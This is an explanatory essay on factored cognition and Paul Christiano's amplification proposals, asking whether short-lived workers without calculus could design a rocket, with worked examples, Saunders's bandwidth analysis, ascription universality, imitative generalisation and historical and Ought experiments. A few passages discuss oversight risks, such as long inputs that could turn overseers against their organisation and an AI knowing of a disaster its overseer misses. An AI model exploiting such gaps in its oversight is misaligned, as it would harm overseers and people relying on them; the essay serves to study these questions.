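An index could spare the workers even that, by showing them what to look up. With ten choices on each page, an index six pages deep can cover a million entries, and at a minute per page, a worker with 15 minutes has nine left when she finds the right entry. But she has to choose correctly six times in a row, and if she gets each choice right 90% of the time, she reaches the right entry only 53% of the time.

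The index must also use words the worker knows. A worker who notices that the rocket gets lighter as it burns fuel won't look under "integration", because she has never heard of it. She needs an entry such as "something I am calculating with keeps changing", and only someone who has seen many such problems, and knows what solves them, could write it. The index therefore relies on its maker's understanding instead of the workers'. That is a gain if one index maker can serve a million workers, but in Yudkowsky's version of the challenge everyone lives for one day, so it is unclear how anyone could learn enough to write the index.

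### Theories that nobody holds

Textbooks, specialists and indexes all depend on each piece of knowledge ending up in somebody's head. Christiano thinks this isn't necessary. In his reply to the commenter with the ants, he said the workers need to break up the representation of the knowledge as well as the work. His example was a theory that reality is the one object satisfying two constraints, A and B, with one worker responsible for representing A and another for representing B.

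A small piece of calculus shows what he may have had in mind. The theory describes a quantity that changes over time.

- Constraint A: the quantity grows at a rate equal to its own size.
- Constraint B: at time 0 its size is 1.

Infinitely many quantities satisfy each constraint alone, but only one satisfies both. A third worker, who has seen neither constraint, has to find that quantity's size at time 0.5. She asks the worker with B where to start, and learns that the size is 1 at time 0. She then asks the worker with A how much a quantity of size 1 grows in a tenth of a unit of time, and he answers about 0.1. She asks again for size 1.1, then for size 1.21, and after five rounds she has 1.61. With steps of a hundredth instead, she gets 1.645.

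The correct answer is about 1.649. A mathematician would recognise the quantity as the exponential function eˣ and get the number from a calculator. The three workers have never heard of that function, but together they can work out its value at any point, to any accuracy. They could handle a much larger theory in the same way, with an extra constraint for each new law.

Christiano asked the commenter whether people can do anything with knowledge in their heads that a group can't do when the knowledge is spread among its members. One possibility is noticing a pattern that spans separate pieces of knowledge. At time 0.1 the quantity is about 1.105, and at time 0.2 it is about 1.221, which is 1.105 squared. In general, the size at the sum of two times is the product of the sizes at each time. This property makes logarithms useful and leads quickly to the formula for a rocket's gain in speed.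 Any worker could confirm it with a calculator in a minute. But the workers with A and B only answer the questions that come to them, and no one has a reason to ask how the two sizes are related.

### Calculus without a calculus course

Pointers let workers apply the rules of calculus to expressions they never see in full. For example, workers could find the rate of change of x² × (5x + 1) with each part hidden behind a pointer.

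```
"What is the rate of change of [P]?"          15x² + 2x
   [P] opens to: [Q] times [R]
 |
 |-- "What is the rate of change of [Q]?"     2x
 |      [Q] opens to: x squared
 |
 |-- "What is the rate of change of [R]?"     5
        [R] opens to: [U] plus [V]
      |
      |-- "... of [U]?"                       5
      |      [U] opens to: 5 times x
      |
      |-- "... of [V]?"                       0
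             [V] opens to: 1
```

The top worker opens P just far enough to see that it is one thing times another. The rule for products tells him to multiply the rate of change of Q by R, multiply Q by the rate of change of R, and add the two. He sends off two questions and puts the answers together as

2x × (5x + 1) + x² × 5 = 15x² + 2x

He may also leave the final tidying to someone else. His contribution would be the same if Q and R were each a thousand pages long.

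Each worker here needs one rule, which takes minutes to learn, but he has to know that it is the right rule. Christiano's idea of meta-execution addresses this by turning a worker's own decision into a question for other workers. Instead of one person answering a question about the rate of change of P, a team works out what a person in that situation should do next. In the version Ought describes, workers reach even the wording of the original question through pointers. One pointer leads to the first word and another to the remaining words, and each word can be opened into its letters.

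Christiano's readers have found this hard to picture. One reader, who posted the question *What does meta execution without indirection look like*, had trouble seeing what the extra level was for. The reader's best guess was that without it, the tree would start from the specific question that needs an answer instead of the general question of what the agent should do next.

With a calculus textbook behind one of the pointers, a team could deal with P like this:

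1. One worker reads the original question and reports that it is about a rate of change.
2. Another opens P by one layer and reports that it consists of two things multiplied together.
3. A third searches the textbook for the rate of change of two things multiplied together and finds the rule.
4. A fourth reads the rule and writes down the two questions that the original worker should ask.

Nobody on the team had to know the product rule or when to use it. Every decision now takes at least four workers instead of one, but if the system stores the team's plan, it can reuse the plan for any other product, because no one examined what Q or R contained.

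For knowledge of this kind, meta-execution seems a good answer to the learning-time argument. It replaces a 150-hour course with a series of lookups, each short enough for a 15-minute worker. But the textbook must list the right rule under a description the third worker can match, so meta-execution is much better suited to using calculus than to discovering it.

The answer also depends on what the workers can write down for one another. When somebody stops work to wait for an answer, Ought would let a different person pick up the task. Whatever the first person had in mind is lost, so the notes have to bring the second to roughly the same state of mind. This works well for a half-finished multiplication, but notes on a half-formed idea about why a method keeps failing may take longer to read than the worker has.

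Ought has a similar doubt about reflection, a feature that would let workers inspect the record of the whole question tree to find mistakes that no one could see from their own part of it. Understanding a large computation is itself a large problem, and each worker sees only a small part of it. If the workers could together do this well, they could use reflection to fix their other weaknesses as a group, but they may have to overcome those weaknesses first.

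### Is intuition only a faster route?

The differentiation example fits Christiano's claim that formal rules are easy to distribute and that intuition only saves time. At every step, the form of the expression determines which rule comes next, so workers who follow the rules will get the right answer.

Going in the other direction is harder. To find how far a rocket travels while its engine burns, an engineer adds up its speed over time. The speed involves a logarithm, so she needs to integrate ln x, which means finding a function whose rate of change is ln x. The standard trick is to write ln x as 1 × ln x and then use a rule for integrating products, which gives

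x × ln x − x

Anyone who has the product rule can check this answer in a few steps. But a worker who looks at ln x sees one function, not a product, and he can't learn from the rule that he should multiply by 1 first. The formal rules of calculus allow that step, but they also allow him to multiply and divide by 7, or to add and subtract x², and most allowed steps don't bring him closer to the answer.

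The workers could try every legal step and would eventually find the right sequence. With ten options at each step, a twenty-step derivation has 10²⁰ possible routes. An expert whose intuition narrows the ten options to two would have about a million to try. Her intuition is in principle only a faster way to reach the same conclusion, as Christiano says, but in this example it makes the search about a hundred trillion times faster.

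Mathematicians integrated by skill and guesswork for about three centuries, but their intuition turned out to be replaceable. In 1969 Robert Risch published a procedure that can integrate a very large class of functions without tricks, and a team of workers could carry it out with pointers. Christiano's claim therefore seems right about any subject in which people have formalised how to choose the steps as well as the steps themselves. Where they have formalised only the steps, his workers can check an expert's results but may be unable to find them.

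Workers designing a rocket often don't need the formula, since they can add up the distance in small pieces, as they did with the speed. This doesn't work for Yudkowsky's challenge, because there they have to produce the new method itself.

### Who notices that something matters?

The commenter who brought up Go had another reason to doubt that short-lived workers could manage without intuition. He thought many searches for a good solution have a "wide" state, meaning that the searcher's next step depends on what she keeps in mind about where she is, where she has been, and which directions she had judged promising.

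He granted that the state sometimes compresses very well. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best plan within a set of limits, stores its whole state in a single table. One worker can update the table by one step and pass it to another, who doesn't need to know about the earlier steps. But he didn't expect creative research to compress so well, which is why his scientist needs a week to catch up.

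Christiano answered that the workers could spread the state across many people, much as they would a theory, but he called it an open question whether that works. The difficulty comes when the next step depends on a small part of the state and nobody can tell in advance which part. The quantity of information is probably not the obstacle, since pointers can handle a state of any size.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain works, thinks of a person's understanding as a huge number of small routines that mostly sit idle until a situation arises in which they can contribute. He compares this to a team meeting where you sit quietly until a colleague suggests something you tried last week without success, and then you speak up at once, unasked. Factored cognition may lack this, because each worker in effect presents a report and leaves the meeting, and so can't speak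 up if something important they know becomes relevant later. Byrnes is only cautiously pessimistic about the approach and thinks it might work anyway.

On a rocket, the missed remark could be that propellant sloshes around in a half-empty tank and can rock the whole vehicle. One worker has to decide how quickly the engine should swivel to correct a tilt. If the engine swivels in time with the sloshing, every correction can make the rocking worse. Someone in another branch may know all about sloshing, but she was asked only how much propellant remains after a minute, and she left once she had answered. The worker on steering could look up sloshing in the index in six minutes, but he has no reason to think he should.

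Shared memory partly helps with this. In Ought's proposed workspaces, people could keep revising their answers. When an answer changed, the system would mark the work that relied on the old one as stale, and another worker would review it. A revised figure for the remaining propellant would reach everyone who had used the old figure, but not the worker on steering, who never used it.

The organisation could also imitate Byrnes's idle routines. Anyone who learns something that might matter elsewhere could leave a warning in the store with a description of when it applies, and other workers could compare every new question with every warning. With 10,000 questions and a million warnings, a billion workers could make all ten billion comparisons in ten minutes, at a minute each. Distillation might greatly reduce this work, because a trained model could learn to recognise which warnings fit which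 questions. The warnings would alert workers to sloshing as long as somebody had already discovered that it affects the steering.

An invention often depends on a connection that nobody has made yet. Hessian-free optimisation, for example, combines two facts. The first is that conjugate gradients, a method from the 1950s, can solve a huge set of equations without reading the full table of numbers that defines them. It only requires the table's product with one chosen direction at a time. The second is that you can find the Hessian's product with a direction by measuring the slopes before and after a small move in that direction.

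Using the second fact takes only arithmetic. Suppose a network has two weights, x and y, and its error is 3x² + 2xy + y². When both weights are 1, the slopes are 8 and 4. When x increases to 1.1, they become 8.6 and 4.2. Dividing the changes, 0.6 and 0.2, by 0.1 gives 6 and 2, which is how strongly each slope responds to x. With a million weights, this method uses two lists of a million slopes instead of a table with a trillion entries.

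If both facts are in the store, the workers could find the connection by comparing every pair of results. A store of 1,000 results has 499,500 pairs. At 15 minutes per pair, that is about 125,000 hours, or 62 years of full-time work for one person, which a large organisation could easily complete. A million results would take about 62 million years, so the organisation would need some way to guess which pairs are worth examining. The ability to make that guess is much of what a researcher gains from years of study. The worker who received the right pair would also have to see, within 15 minutes, why anyone would want to avoid writing out the table.

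## What knowledge cannot be reasoned out or written down?

A worker who works for only 15 minutes can use a great deal of knowledge if somebody has written it down where she can find it. But a good translator couldn't write down most of what she knows, because she doesn't know how she does it. And nobody can tell just by thinking whether a new rocket engine will shake itself to pieces, so somebody has to fire it to find out.

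### What a translator can't explain

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has commented on much of Christiano's work, pointed out that some skills can't be split into smaller tasks. A bilingual person has seen a huge number of English phrases alongside their French equivalents, and her brain has learned to turn one into the other. She can't inspect what it learned, only read a passage and see which translation comes to mind. Christiano grants the point in *Universality and security amplification*. If she can use her knowledge of French only by applying it to a sentence, she can't divide the translation among people who each see part of the sentence.

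The French sentence "Son avocat lui a posé un lapin" can mean "His lawyer stood him up", though word by word it is about a lawyer putting down a rabbit. If each worker sees only two or three words, one will translate "un lapin" as "a rabbit", and another will have to guess whether "avocat" means "lawyer" or "avocado".

The workers can fix some of this. They can look up the noun and verb together in a dictionary of idioms, which will list "poser un lapin". They can ask what the rest of the page is about, which should rule out the avocado. The sentence doesn't show whether the client is a man or a woman, so they should look for that earlier in the text. Each of these fixes is a rule that someone who knows French has put into words. But a translator also has to decide whether "stood him up" is too casual for this narrator, which no dictionary covers. She can decide because she has just read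 forty pages in the narrator's voice.

Christiano proposes to keep splitting tasks and accept that the translations would get worse. After enough rounds, the system might have no knowledge of French left and could only refer its user to a dictionary.

People who have never studied engineering have no engineering skill to lose, so in that respect this problem doesn't apply to the rocket question. But they may need to gain some. An experienced test engineer might sense from a jagged pressure reading that something is wrong before she can say what, because she has looked at hundreds of whole readings. Workers who each see a few numbers for a few minutes have no chance to develop that sense.

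### How much may a worker see at once?

How much is lost depends on how much each worker can take in. In 2018 William Saunders, an AI safety researcher, tried to work out exactly what Christiano was proposing and found two different versions in Christiano's writing.

In high-bandwidth oversight, the worker can read as much as she has time for in her 15 minutes or her day, such as the whole French passage or a chapter of a calculus textbook. In low-bandwidth oversight, she can respond only to inputs from a fixed, limited set, and she handles anything larger through pointers, without looking at it. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would be pretty safe and a set of 10³⁰ pretty unsafe, but he wasn't sure where between them it would become unsafe. Saunders worked out roughly how much a worker could see under each limit.

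| What the worker sees | With 10⁸ possible inputs | With 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Lower-case letters in any order | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| A picture in 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

The sentence about the lawyer would just about fit under the lower limit, but the paragraph around it wouldn't.

Christiano wants such tight limits for security. A long input might contain an argument that turns a worker against the organisation, and every copy of that worker would be persuaded by it too. If the set of possible inputs is small enough, people can search it for attacks in advance.

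They could even record what a worker does with every possible input and then replace her with the table of answers. At 30 seconds per answer, a table with 10⁸ entries would take about 830,000 hours to fill in, or roughly five months for a thousand people. Saunders concluded that if you don't believe many copies of such a table could do a task, you shouldn't believe that low-bandwidth workers could either. That makes the rocket question sound much harder, because the organisation would consist of one table that somebody consults an enormous number of times.

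Saunders thought it was easy to become overconfident by mixing the two versions. A reader finds it plausible that people with 15 minutes each could divide up hard work, and then takes Christiano's optimism as further support, although Christiano was optimistic mainly about the version with narrow inputs. Saunders thought that version would require humans to work out how to reason explicitly before the AI could learn from the result, so he didn't see it as really about an AI learning to reason from humans. He became more nervous about the whole approach but still favoured experiments with wide inputs, partly because if those fail, narrow inputs will fail too.

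Christiano had some evidence that a task people do by instinct can be done with narrow inputs. He played three rounds of a game in which two people argue about what a photograph shows. One player says it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, defends this by saying that two lines meet at about 60 degrees at the edge of the left ear, and continues down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano thought the honest player could win quite easily, and he took this as a strong sign that amplification could classify images by following the same claims upwards from the pixels.

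Three rounds are not many, and both players could see the whole photograph. They recognized the cat by sight, and the chain of claims only showed the judge that they were right. Workers who started from the pixels would have to search for pairs of lines that might be ears. That would take much longer, but it is probably possible because people can name the parts of a cat, which is easier than naming the parts of a narrator's voice.

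### Ramanujan and the numbered houses

Mathematics has this problem too, because mathematicians write out their proofs but not how they thought of them. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), Zhu gives the example of Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician who compiled nearly 3,900 results in his short life and often couldn't explain where they came from, except by crediting his family's goddess.

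A friend once read Ramanujan a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as those to its right. Ramanujan answered at once with a continued fraction, an endless series of fractions nested inside one another, that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. When the friend asked how he did it, Ramanujan said he had known immediately that the answer was a continued fraction, then asked himself which one, and the answer came to him.

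The puzzle comes down to finding whole numbers with x² = n(n + 1)/2, and the relevant fraction is the one for the square root of 2:

√2 = 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)))

Cutting off the continued fraction for √2 at successive points gives 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169 and 577/408. Every second fraction, starting with 3/2, corresponds to a street of n houses and a house number x. For 577/408, subtracting 1 from the top number and halving the result gives n = 288, and halving the bottom number gives x = 204. The house numbers on either side of house 204 add up to 20,706.

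Workers who know only arithmetic could solve the original puzzle by trying all 451 possible streets. They would find one street that works, but nothing to suggest a continued fraction. If they also collected the shorter streets that work, they would have lengths of 1, 8, 49 and 288. With some patience, they might notice that each length from 49 onwards is six times the previous one, minus the one before that, plus 2. That rule generates every street that works, so in this case a group could replace Ramanujan's insight with a search and some curiosity. This is possible because the puzzle has small answers that anyone can find by trial.

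Zhu had no doubt that people can check Ramanujan's results by explicit reasoning, because mathematicians have since proved nearly all of them, but he doubted that explicit reasoning could replicate the intuitions behind them. As far as he knew, nobody since had thought in Ramanujan's style. A commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* disputed that Ramanujan was so different from other brilliant mathematicians, and suggested that anyone who could imitate today's Fields medallists could imitate him too, but admitted to not having read much about him. Even if the commenter is right, the workers would still need the intuition of an ordinary Fields medallist, which nobody knows how to write down either.

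Zhu was really asking about an AI that proves theorems the way Ramanujan did. The workers can follow pointers into the AI's program, which they couldn't do with Ramanujan's brain. Another commenter guessed that they would have to find out how and why the program works, then reproduce the same kind of reasoning. The commenter thought this was plausible but might take a great deal of work, because the workers might need new theories to understand what they found.

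### Two thousand engine tests

Even if the workers reason well, they also need facts about the world. Those facts can be expensive to obtain, as they were for the F-1, the engine that lifted the Saturn V Moon rocket.

Each F-1 burned more than two and a half tonnes of propellant a second. It sprayed kerosene and liquid oxygen into the combustion chamber through the injector, a plate about a metre wide with thousands of holes. If the burning became slightly uneven, a pressure wave could sweep around the chamber. The wave changed how the propellant burned wherever it passed, which could strengthen the wave. This feedback, called combustion instability, could wreck an engine in a fraction of a second. It destroyed an F-1 on a test stand in June 1962.

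Many people at NASA and Rocketdyne, which built the F-1 engine, knew calculus, but none of them could calculate which injector would be stable, so they had to build injectors and fire them. Joseph Oefelein and Vigor Yang's *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (1993) reports about 2,000 full-scale tests. The design that worked had copper baffles, low walls that divided the injector's face into compartments and obstructed the pressure waves. When engineers deliberately disturbed the combustion, the final engine became stable again within about a tenth of a second.

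At two tests a day, 2,000 tests take almost three years. A billion workers can't shorten that by thinking harder, though they might choose the tests better. The earlier search for the best upper stage was quick because the workers already had a formula for the speed of each design. No such formula existed for the F-1's injector, so each answer required running the engine.

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who later wrote about his field's history, found the same thing in aircraft design. *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990) sorts engineering knowledge into six categories, and calculus belongs to only one of them, theoretical tools. The others include measured data, the criteria a good design has to meet, and the practical know-how people pick up on the job.

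One of Vincenti's cases is a long series of propeller tests at Stanford University that began in 1916. Existing theory couldn't predict a propeller's performance well enough for designers, so William Durand and Everett Lesley varied the shape of model propellers step by step, measured each one in a wind tunnel, and published the results. Workers without calculus could follow such a procedure and use the results. They would have more trouble with another of his cases, the setting of flush rivets, which lie level with an aircraft's skin. Factories in the 1930s had to learn how to set them reliably, and much of what they learned remained the manual skill of the riveters.

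### A policy for handling data

Christiano never expected amplification to provide facts of this kind. He told the commenter who thought a week per worker might be enough that everyone already knew amplification couldn't produce empirical knowledge without interacting with the world. It was meant to find a good policy for handling new data. He doesn't mind if the organisation forgets everything its members know about French or engines, as long as it can relearn these things from books, experts and experiments.

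The F-1 tests show what a good policy might involve. Instability came and went unpredictably, so a smooth firing didn't prove much. An injector that goes unstable in one firing out of 50 has about an 82% chance of getting through ten firings without trouble, and it would take 149 smooth firings in a row to be 95% sure that an injector is better than that. The engineers tested stability more quickly by setting off small bombs in the running engine to start a pressure wave and watching whether it died away.

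Measuring a rare failure directly takes too long, so you cause the disturbance yourself and see what happens. Somebody who knows only arithmetic can follow that reasoning, and might even come up with it. A worker who knew nothing about pressure waves would have less reason to think of a bomb. But she could ask why some firings were smooth and others rough, and a policy of repeatedly asking why two similar engines behaved differently could make a lot of progress.

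The organisation could also hire experts, such as the translator or the test engineer, and treat their answers as data, since Christiano counts human expertise among the sources it can draw on. That is a reasonable plan for building a rocket today, but it would stop working once the AI surpasses every expert, which is the situation amplification is meant for.

Christiano's reply focuses less on what the workers know than on whether people who had never trained for a task would still be universal. He calls a worker with narrow inputs and few skills an "impoverished overseer", and in *Universality and security amplification* he asks whether groups of such workers could become arbitrarily smart or would get stuck. If they could, their answers to a limited set of simple questions would form a core of reasoning from which everything else follows. Nobody has written down such a core. Christiano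 guessed that if amplification works well, there is about a 50% chance it will rest on a core we understand and a 50% chance it will rest on a messy one learned from humans.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in two billion years

According to Zhu's FAQ, Christiano thinks that most humans above some threshold of intelligence are universal reasoners but chimpanzees aren't. A universal reasoner can carry out any computation by thinking for long enough, with notes if necessary. Zhu adds that all difficult insights come from chains of easier ones, so such a reasoner should eventually reach any of them.

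To make this more believable, Zhu estimates how long a person with an IQ of 120 who knows only arithmetic would need to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. His estimate rests on four assumptions:

1. Someone with an IQ of 180 who starts from arithmetic could prove the theorem in 2,000 years.
2. Someone with an IQ of 160 could make as much progress in 100 years as that person makes in one.
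3. Someone with an IQ of 140 could do the same relative to someone with an IQ of 160.
4. Someone with an IQ of 120 could do the same relative to someone with an IQ of 140.

The total is 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100, or two billion years.

The 2,000 years are hard to check against history. Case Western Reserve University's *Professor finds complex mathematics theorem can be proved more simply* recounts that generations of mathematicians failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in the nearly 350 years before Andrew Wiles succeeded in 1995. They had colleagues and libraries, and they started from far more than arithmetic. Science News' *Mathematician puts Fermat's Last Theorem on an axiomatic diet* describes the theoretical machinery the proof needed as almost unimaginably complex. If that machinery took 500 mathematicians 30 years each, that is 15,000 years of work, more than seven times the 2,000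 years Zhu allows. Zhu's genius could skip many of their dead ends, but only if she could recognise them.

She would also have to develop mathematics that seems unrelated to her problem. In Smithsonian Magazine's *The Romance of Fermat's Last Theorem*, Wiles recalls that he put the theorem aside because the only available techniques were 130 years old and didn't seem to reach the root of the problem. He returned to it in the 1980s, after another mathematician connected it to the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture, which concerns a different kind of equation. Other people had posed that conjecture for reasons unrelated to Fermat's theorem, and somebody working alone on the theorem for 2,000 years might never have a reason to pose it.

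The three factors of 100 are guesses. IQ ranks people against one another and doesn't measure amounts of thinking. Roughly one person in 20 million would score 180, and no test can reliably identify that person. If each factor were 1,000, the estimate would be two trillion years, over a hundred times the age of the universe. That wouldn't affect Zhu's argument, which only requires the time to be finite.

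But Christiano's argument can't show that the factor is finite. You could add two more steps of 20 points and conclude that someone with an IQ of 80 needs 20 trillion years, and then keep going until you reach a chimpanzee. Christiano thinks chimpanzees would never succeed, so at some point the factor has to become infinite. His estimate assumes, without a reason, that this point lies below an IQ of 120. Someone who can keep only four ideas in mind at once might never complete a step that requires five, if notes don't help. Christiano would expect notes to help, and in mathematics he may well be right.

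Mistakes could also stop her. Leonhard Euler's proof of the case n = 3, from about 1760, had a significant gap that nobody noticed at the time. Someone who works for two billion years will make many such mistakes and build on them. She could eventually guard against them by writing every proof in a formal language, in which checking a step means following a simple rule. A rocket designer can't check her assumptions about engines this way.

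All of this concerns one person who lives a very long time and remembers what they learn. Two billion years of full-time work could also be divided among about 16 trillion workers with 15 minutes each, but they wouldn't remember what the others learned. Even if Zhu's estimate is right for the long-lived person, the 16 trillion workers might not be able to do the same.

### Knowing everything another system knows

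If an AI knows that an engine will fail, the overseer's organisation has to know it too, at about the same time. Being able to work it out eventually is not enough. Christiano tried to define this stronger property in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). He called it ascription universality, an awkward name he chose partly to show that the definition was preliminary.

Suppose a program C predicts how engines will behave, and an organisation A supervises it. To learn what A believes, you ask it. C may not be able to answer questions, so you ascribe beliefs to it in any reasonable way that fits what it does. If a chess program gives up a pawn to gain time, you might say it believes that the time is worth more than the pawn. A then dominates C, from the point of view of some observer, if the observer would always go by A's estimate even after learning what C believes. In symbols,

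E[X | Φ] = E[A(X) | Φ]

where X is any quantity, A(X) is A's estimate of it, E is the observer's expectation, and Φ is any simple fact about the beliefs of A and C.

For example, suppose A gives an engine a 30% chance of failing and C gives it 80%. If A dominates C, an observer who hears both figures will settle on about 30%, because she trusts that A has already considered whatever led C to say 80%. If she instead moves up to 50% after hearing C's figure, she thinks C knows something that A has missed.

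No single organisation can dominate every program, so the definition lets A grow with C. Christiano hopes the increase will be modest. If an organisation with a budget of N worker tasks could run the program, one with a budget of k × N should be able to dominate it, for some fixed number k. The commenter who wanted to reverse-engineer the Ramanujan program doubted that a fixed multiple would be enough. If k is 3, a program that takes a million tasks to run takes three million to understand. If the number of tasks needed to understand it grows with the square of N, it could take a trillion. Another commenter suggested under *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* that an organisation could refuse to use any program it can't understand within its budget. That would be safer, but the overseer would have to reject some very good engines.

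Christiano works through several programs that might be hard to dominate. One simulates a room with two people in it, atom by atom. It contains everything about the people, but only as positions of atoms, so the organisation has to find a rule that translates atoms into statements about people. Similarly, a simulation of burning propellant might contain the information that the injector is about to crack without containing anything labelled "crack". Christiano hopes that finding the translation rule isn't much harder than finding the simulation was. He worries most about programs that predict well for no reason that anybody can state.

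He doesn't prove that any organisation has the property. The definition relies on "reasonable" ways of ascribing beliefs, but he doesn't formally define "reasonable". He thinks none of his practical candidates would plausibly be universal without further mechanisms. The definition also conflicts with narrow inputs. An observer who has read whole French novels knows things that a worker limited to ten words can't learn, so the organisation can't dominate from her point of view. One would have to judge it from the viewpoint of somebody who knows less.

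A commenter asked why anyone should trust that lesser viewpoint. Christiano gave the example of an AI that you would expect to be safe if you didn't know much chemistry. It might still cause a disaster that any chemist could see coming, but he thought you should be pretty happy with such a result overall. With a rocket engine, that is the disaster the overseer most needs to avoid. Christiano conceded that a good definition shouldn't lead to statements like the one about chemistry at all, and he expected to replace his definition.

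### A search for the missing textbook

In *Learning the prior* (2020), Christiano proposed a way to obtain knowledge that people have lost or never had. Beth Barnes explained the method in *Imitative Generalisation* (2021), which gave it the name now used. In ordinary training, a model finds a pattern in examples with the right answers and applies it to new cases, and nobody has to know what the pattern is. In imitative generalisation, a computer searches for a piece of writing, called z, that would help people find the answers themselves.

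People judge how plausible z is before they see any data. They then read z and say how likely it makes each known answer. The search looks for the z with the highest value of

log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

where the xᵢ are the known cases and the yᵢ their answers. Finally, people use the winning z to answer new questions, and a model learns to imitate them. Other models would make most of the judgments, after learning to predict what people would say.

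Suppose the data are 20 engine firings, some smooth and some rough. Every engine with a wide injector and no baffles happened to run on the north test stand, and nearly all the others ran on the south stand. The search produces two candidate notes.

| What z says | Plausibility beforehand | Probability it gives the 20 results | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide injectors without baffles run rough | 1 in 100 | 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 | 0.0012 |
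| Engines on the north stand run rough | 1 in 10,000 | 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 | 0.000036 |
| Nothing, so people guess | 1 | 0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

The note about the north stand fits the data better, and an ordinary model might learn that pattern. It would then predict that a wide engine without baffles will run smoothly on the south stand. People find it hard to believe that the stand matters so much, so the note about baffles comes out ahead by a factor of more than 30, and they correctly predict trouble. They don't need to have studied engines to do this. The note is a sentence they can read and argue about, and other workers can look it up later.

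The same method might recover part of the translator's skill without the translator having to explain it. Given enough passages in both languages, the search could look for the grammar, dictionary and advice that would best help someone who knows no French predict the English versions.

This approach runs into trouble when the best z is too long to read. For example, everything a good translator knows might fill a library. Barnes suggests that people would then consult z with the help of amplification or debate, each seeing only a small part. But that brings back Wei Dai's problem, because the right translation of a sentence may depend on many pieces of advice scattered through z, which no one can pick out in time.

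The best z might also be too strange for people to judge. Someone who had never studied physics would find it very implausible that moving clocks run slow. The best z could even be a list of several million numbers that predicts engine behavior extremely well but that no one can understand. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu discussed this kind of problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), which looks at ways to get an AI to report what it knows. They worried that ordinary training may be a more efficient way to learn how the world works than any process that has to pass through human understanding. If so, a company that insisted on a readable z would end up with a weaker model.

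Imitative generalisation still seems to be mostly a proposal, though researchers have built some simpler methods like it. In *Explaining Datasets in Words* (2024), Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues fitted statistical models whose parameters are short phrases in plain English, which a language model proposes and revises to explain the data better. The phrases describe things like the topic of a group of texts, so a reader can check them quickly. A theory of combustion would be much longer, and the search for one still couldn't start without data from those 2,000 firings.

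## What happened when people worked this way?

In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce the largest tables of logarithms and trigonometric functions yet computed, which the revolutionary government wanted for a new land survey. He had read Adam Smith's description of a pin factory, where each worker does one small part of making a pin, and decided to divide the calculations the same way.

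Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers, described the arrangement in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). Five or six leading mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight people who knew a good deal of mathematics turned the formulas into starting numbers and instructions. Another 60 to 80 people, called computers, filled in the tables using only addition and subtraction.

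They used the method of differences. The logarithm of 1,000 is 3, and the logarithm of 1,001 is larger by 0.00043408. After that, the gap between one entry and the next shrinks by about 0.00000043 each time. A computer who is given these three numbers can subtract to get the next gap, then add that gap to the last entry.

| Number | Gap from the previous entry | Logarithm by this method | Correct logarithm |
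|---|---|---|---|
| 1,001 | 0.00043408 | 3.00043408 | 3.00043408 |
| 1,002 | 0.00043365 | 3.00086773 | 3.00086772 |
| 1,003 | 0.00043322 | 3.00130095 | 3.00130093 |
| 1,004 | 0.00043279 | 3.00173374 | 3.00173371 |

The shrinkage isn't quite constant, so the errors slowly grow. De Prony's computers used more levels of differences, which made the errors far smaller, but the middle group still had to send them new starting numbers at regular intervals.

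Tables like these are useful to people who know no calculus. The rocket that burns 80 of its 100 tonnes gains 3,000 × ln 5 metres per second, and anyone can find ln 5 by looking up the base-10 logarithm of 5 and multiplying it by 2.3026. One worker with the tables gets 4,828 m/s in a minute, while the question tree needed 89 people to get within 6 m/s of that.

According to Babbage, nine-tenths of the human computers knew no arithmetic beyond addition and subtraction, and they usually made fewer mistakes than those who knew more. So people can do their part of a calculation accurately without understanding the whole. But the starting numbers for each column came from people who understood logarithms, and a computer who was given a wrong one couldn't have detected the error. De Prony had separate groups compute the tables twice. Comparing the two copies could reveal mistakes in addition, but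 not a wrong starting number used in both.

### Articles that nobody planned

De Prony's computers never had to use their judgment. In *The Knowledge Accelerator* (2016), Nathan Hahn and colleagues tried a similar arrangement on work that requires some. They paid people on a website for small online jobs to produce articles answering everyday questions, such as how to unclog a bathtub drain. Some workers looked for useful web pages, and others picked out passages, sorted them by topic, merged those on one topic into a section, or edited the result. Each worker saw only part of the article.

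The researchers tried eleven questions. On the whole, readers rated the articles higher than leading web pages on the same subjects. This is better evidence than de Prony's tables that people who know no calculus could design a rocket, because the workers had to decide what was important and the same series of steps worked for many subjects.

But the workers were collecting knowledge that already existed, and they could recognise good advice about drains because they had all seen a drain. If they had to write about combustion instability, they could find passages about baffles but would have trouble telling which to believe when two disagreed. Hahn and colleagues also designed the steps themselves, and a group that had to work out how to divide up the work would face a harder task.

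### Ten minutes each

Between September and November 2018, Ought ran an experiment in which programmers took turns on problems from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both mathematical insight and a working program. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes how the first player had ten minutes to write notes and code, then passed both to someone who had never seen the problem and also had ten minutes. The relay ended when a player computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

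The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They took 288 turns, about seven per problem, for a total of 48 hours of work. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a typical problem, and the average relay got 72 minutes of work. Many relays therefore stopped after about as much work as one person would have needed, and we can't tell how many would have succeeded with a few more hours.

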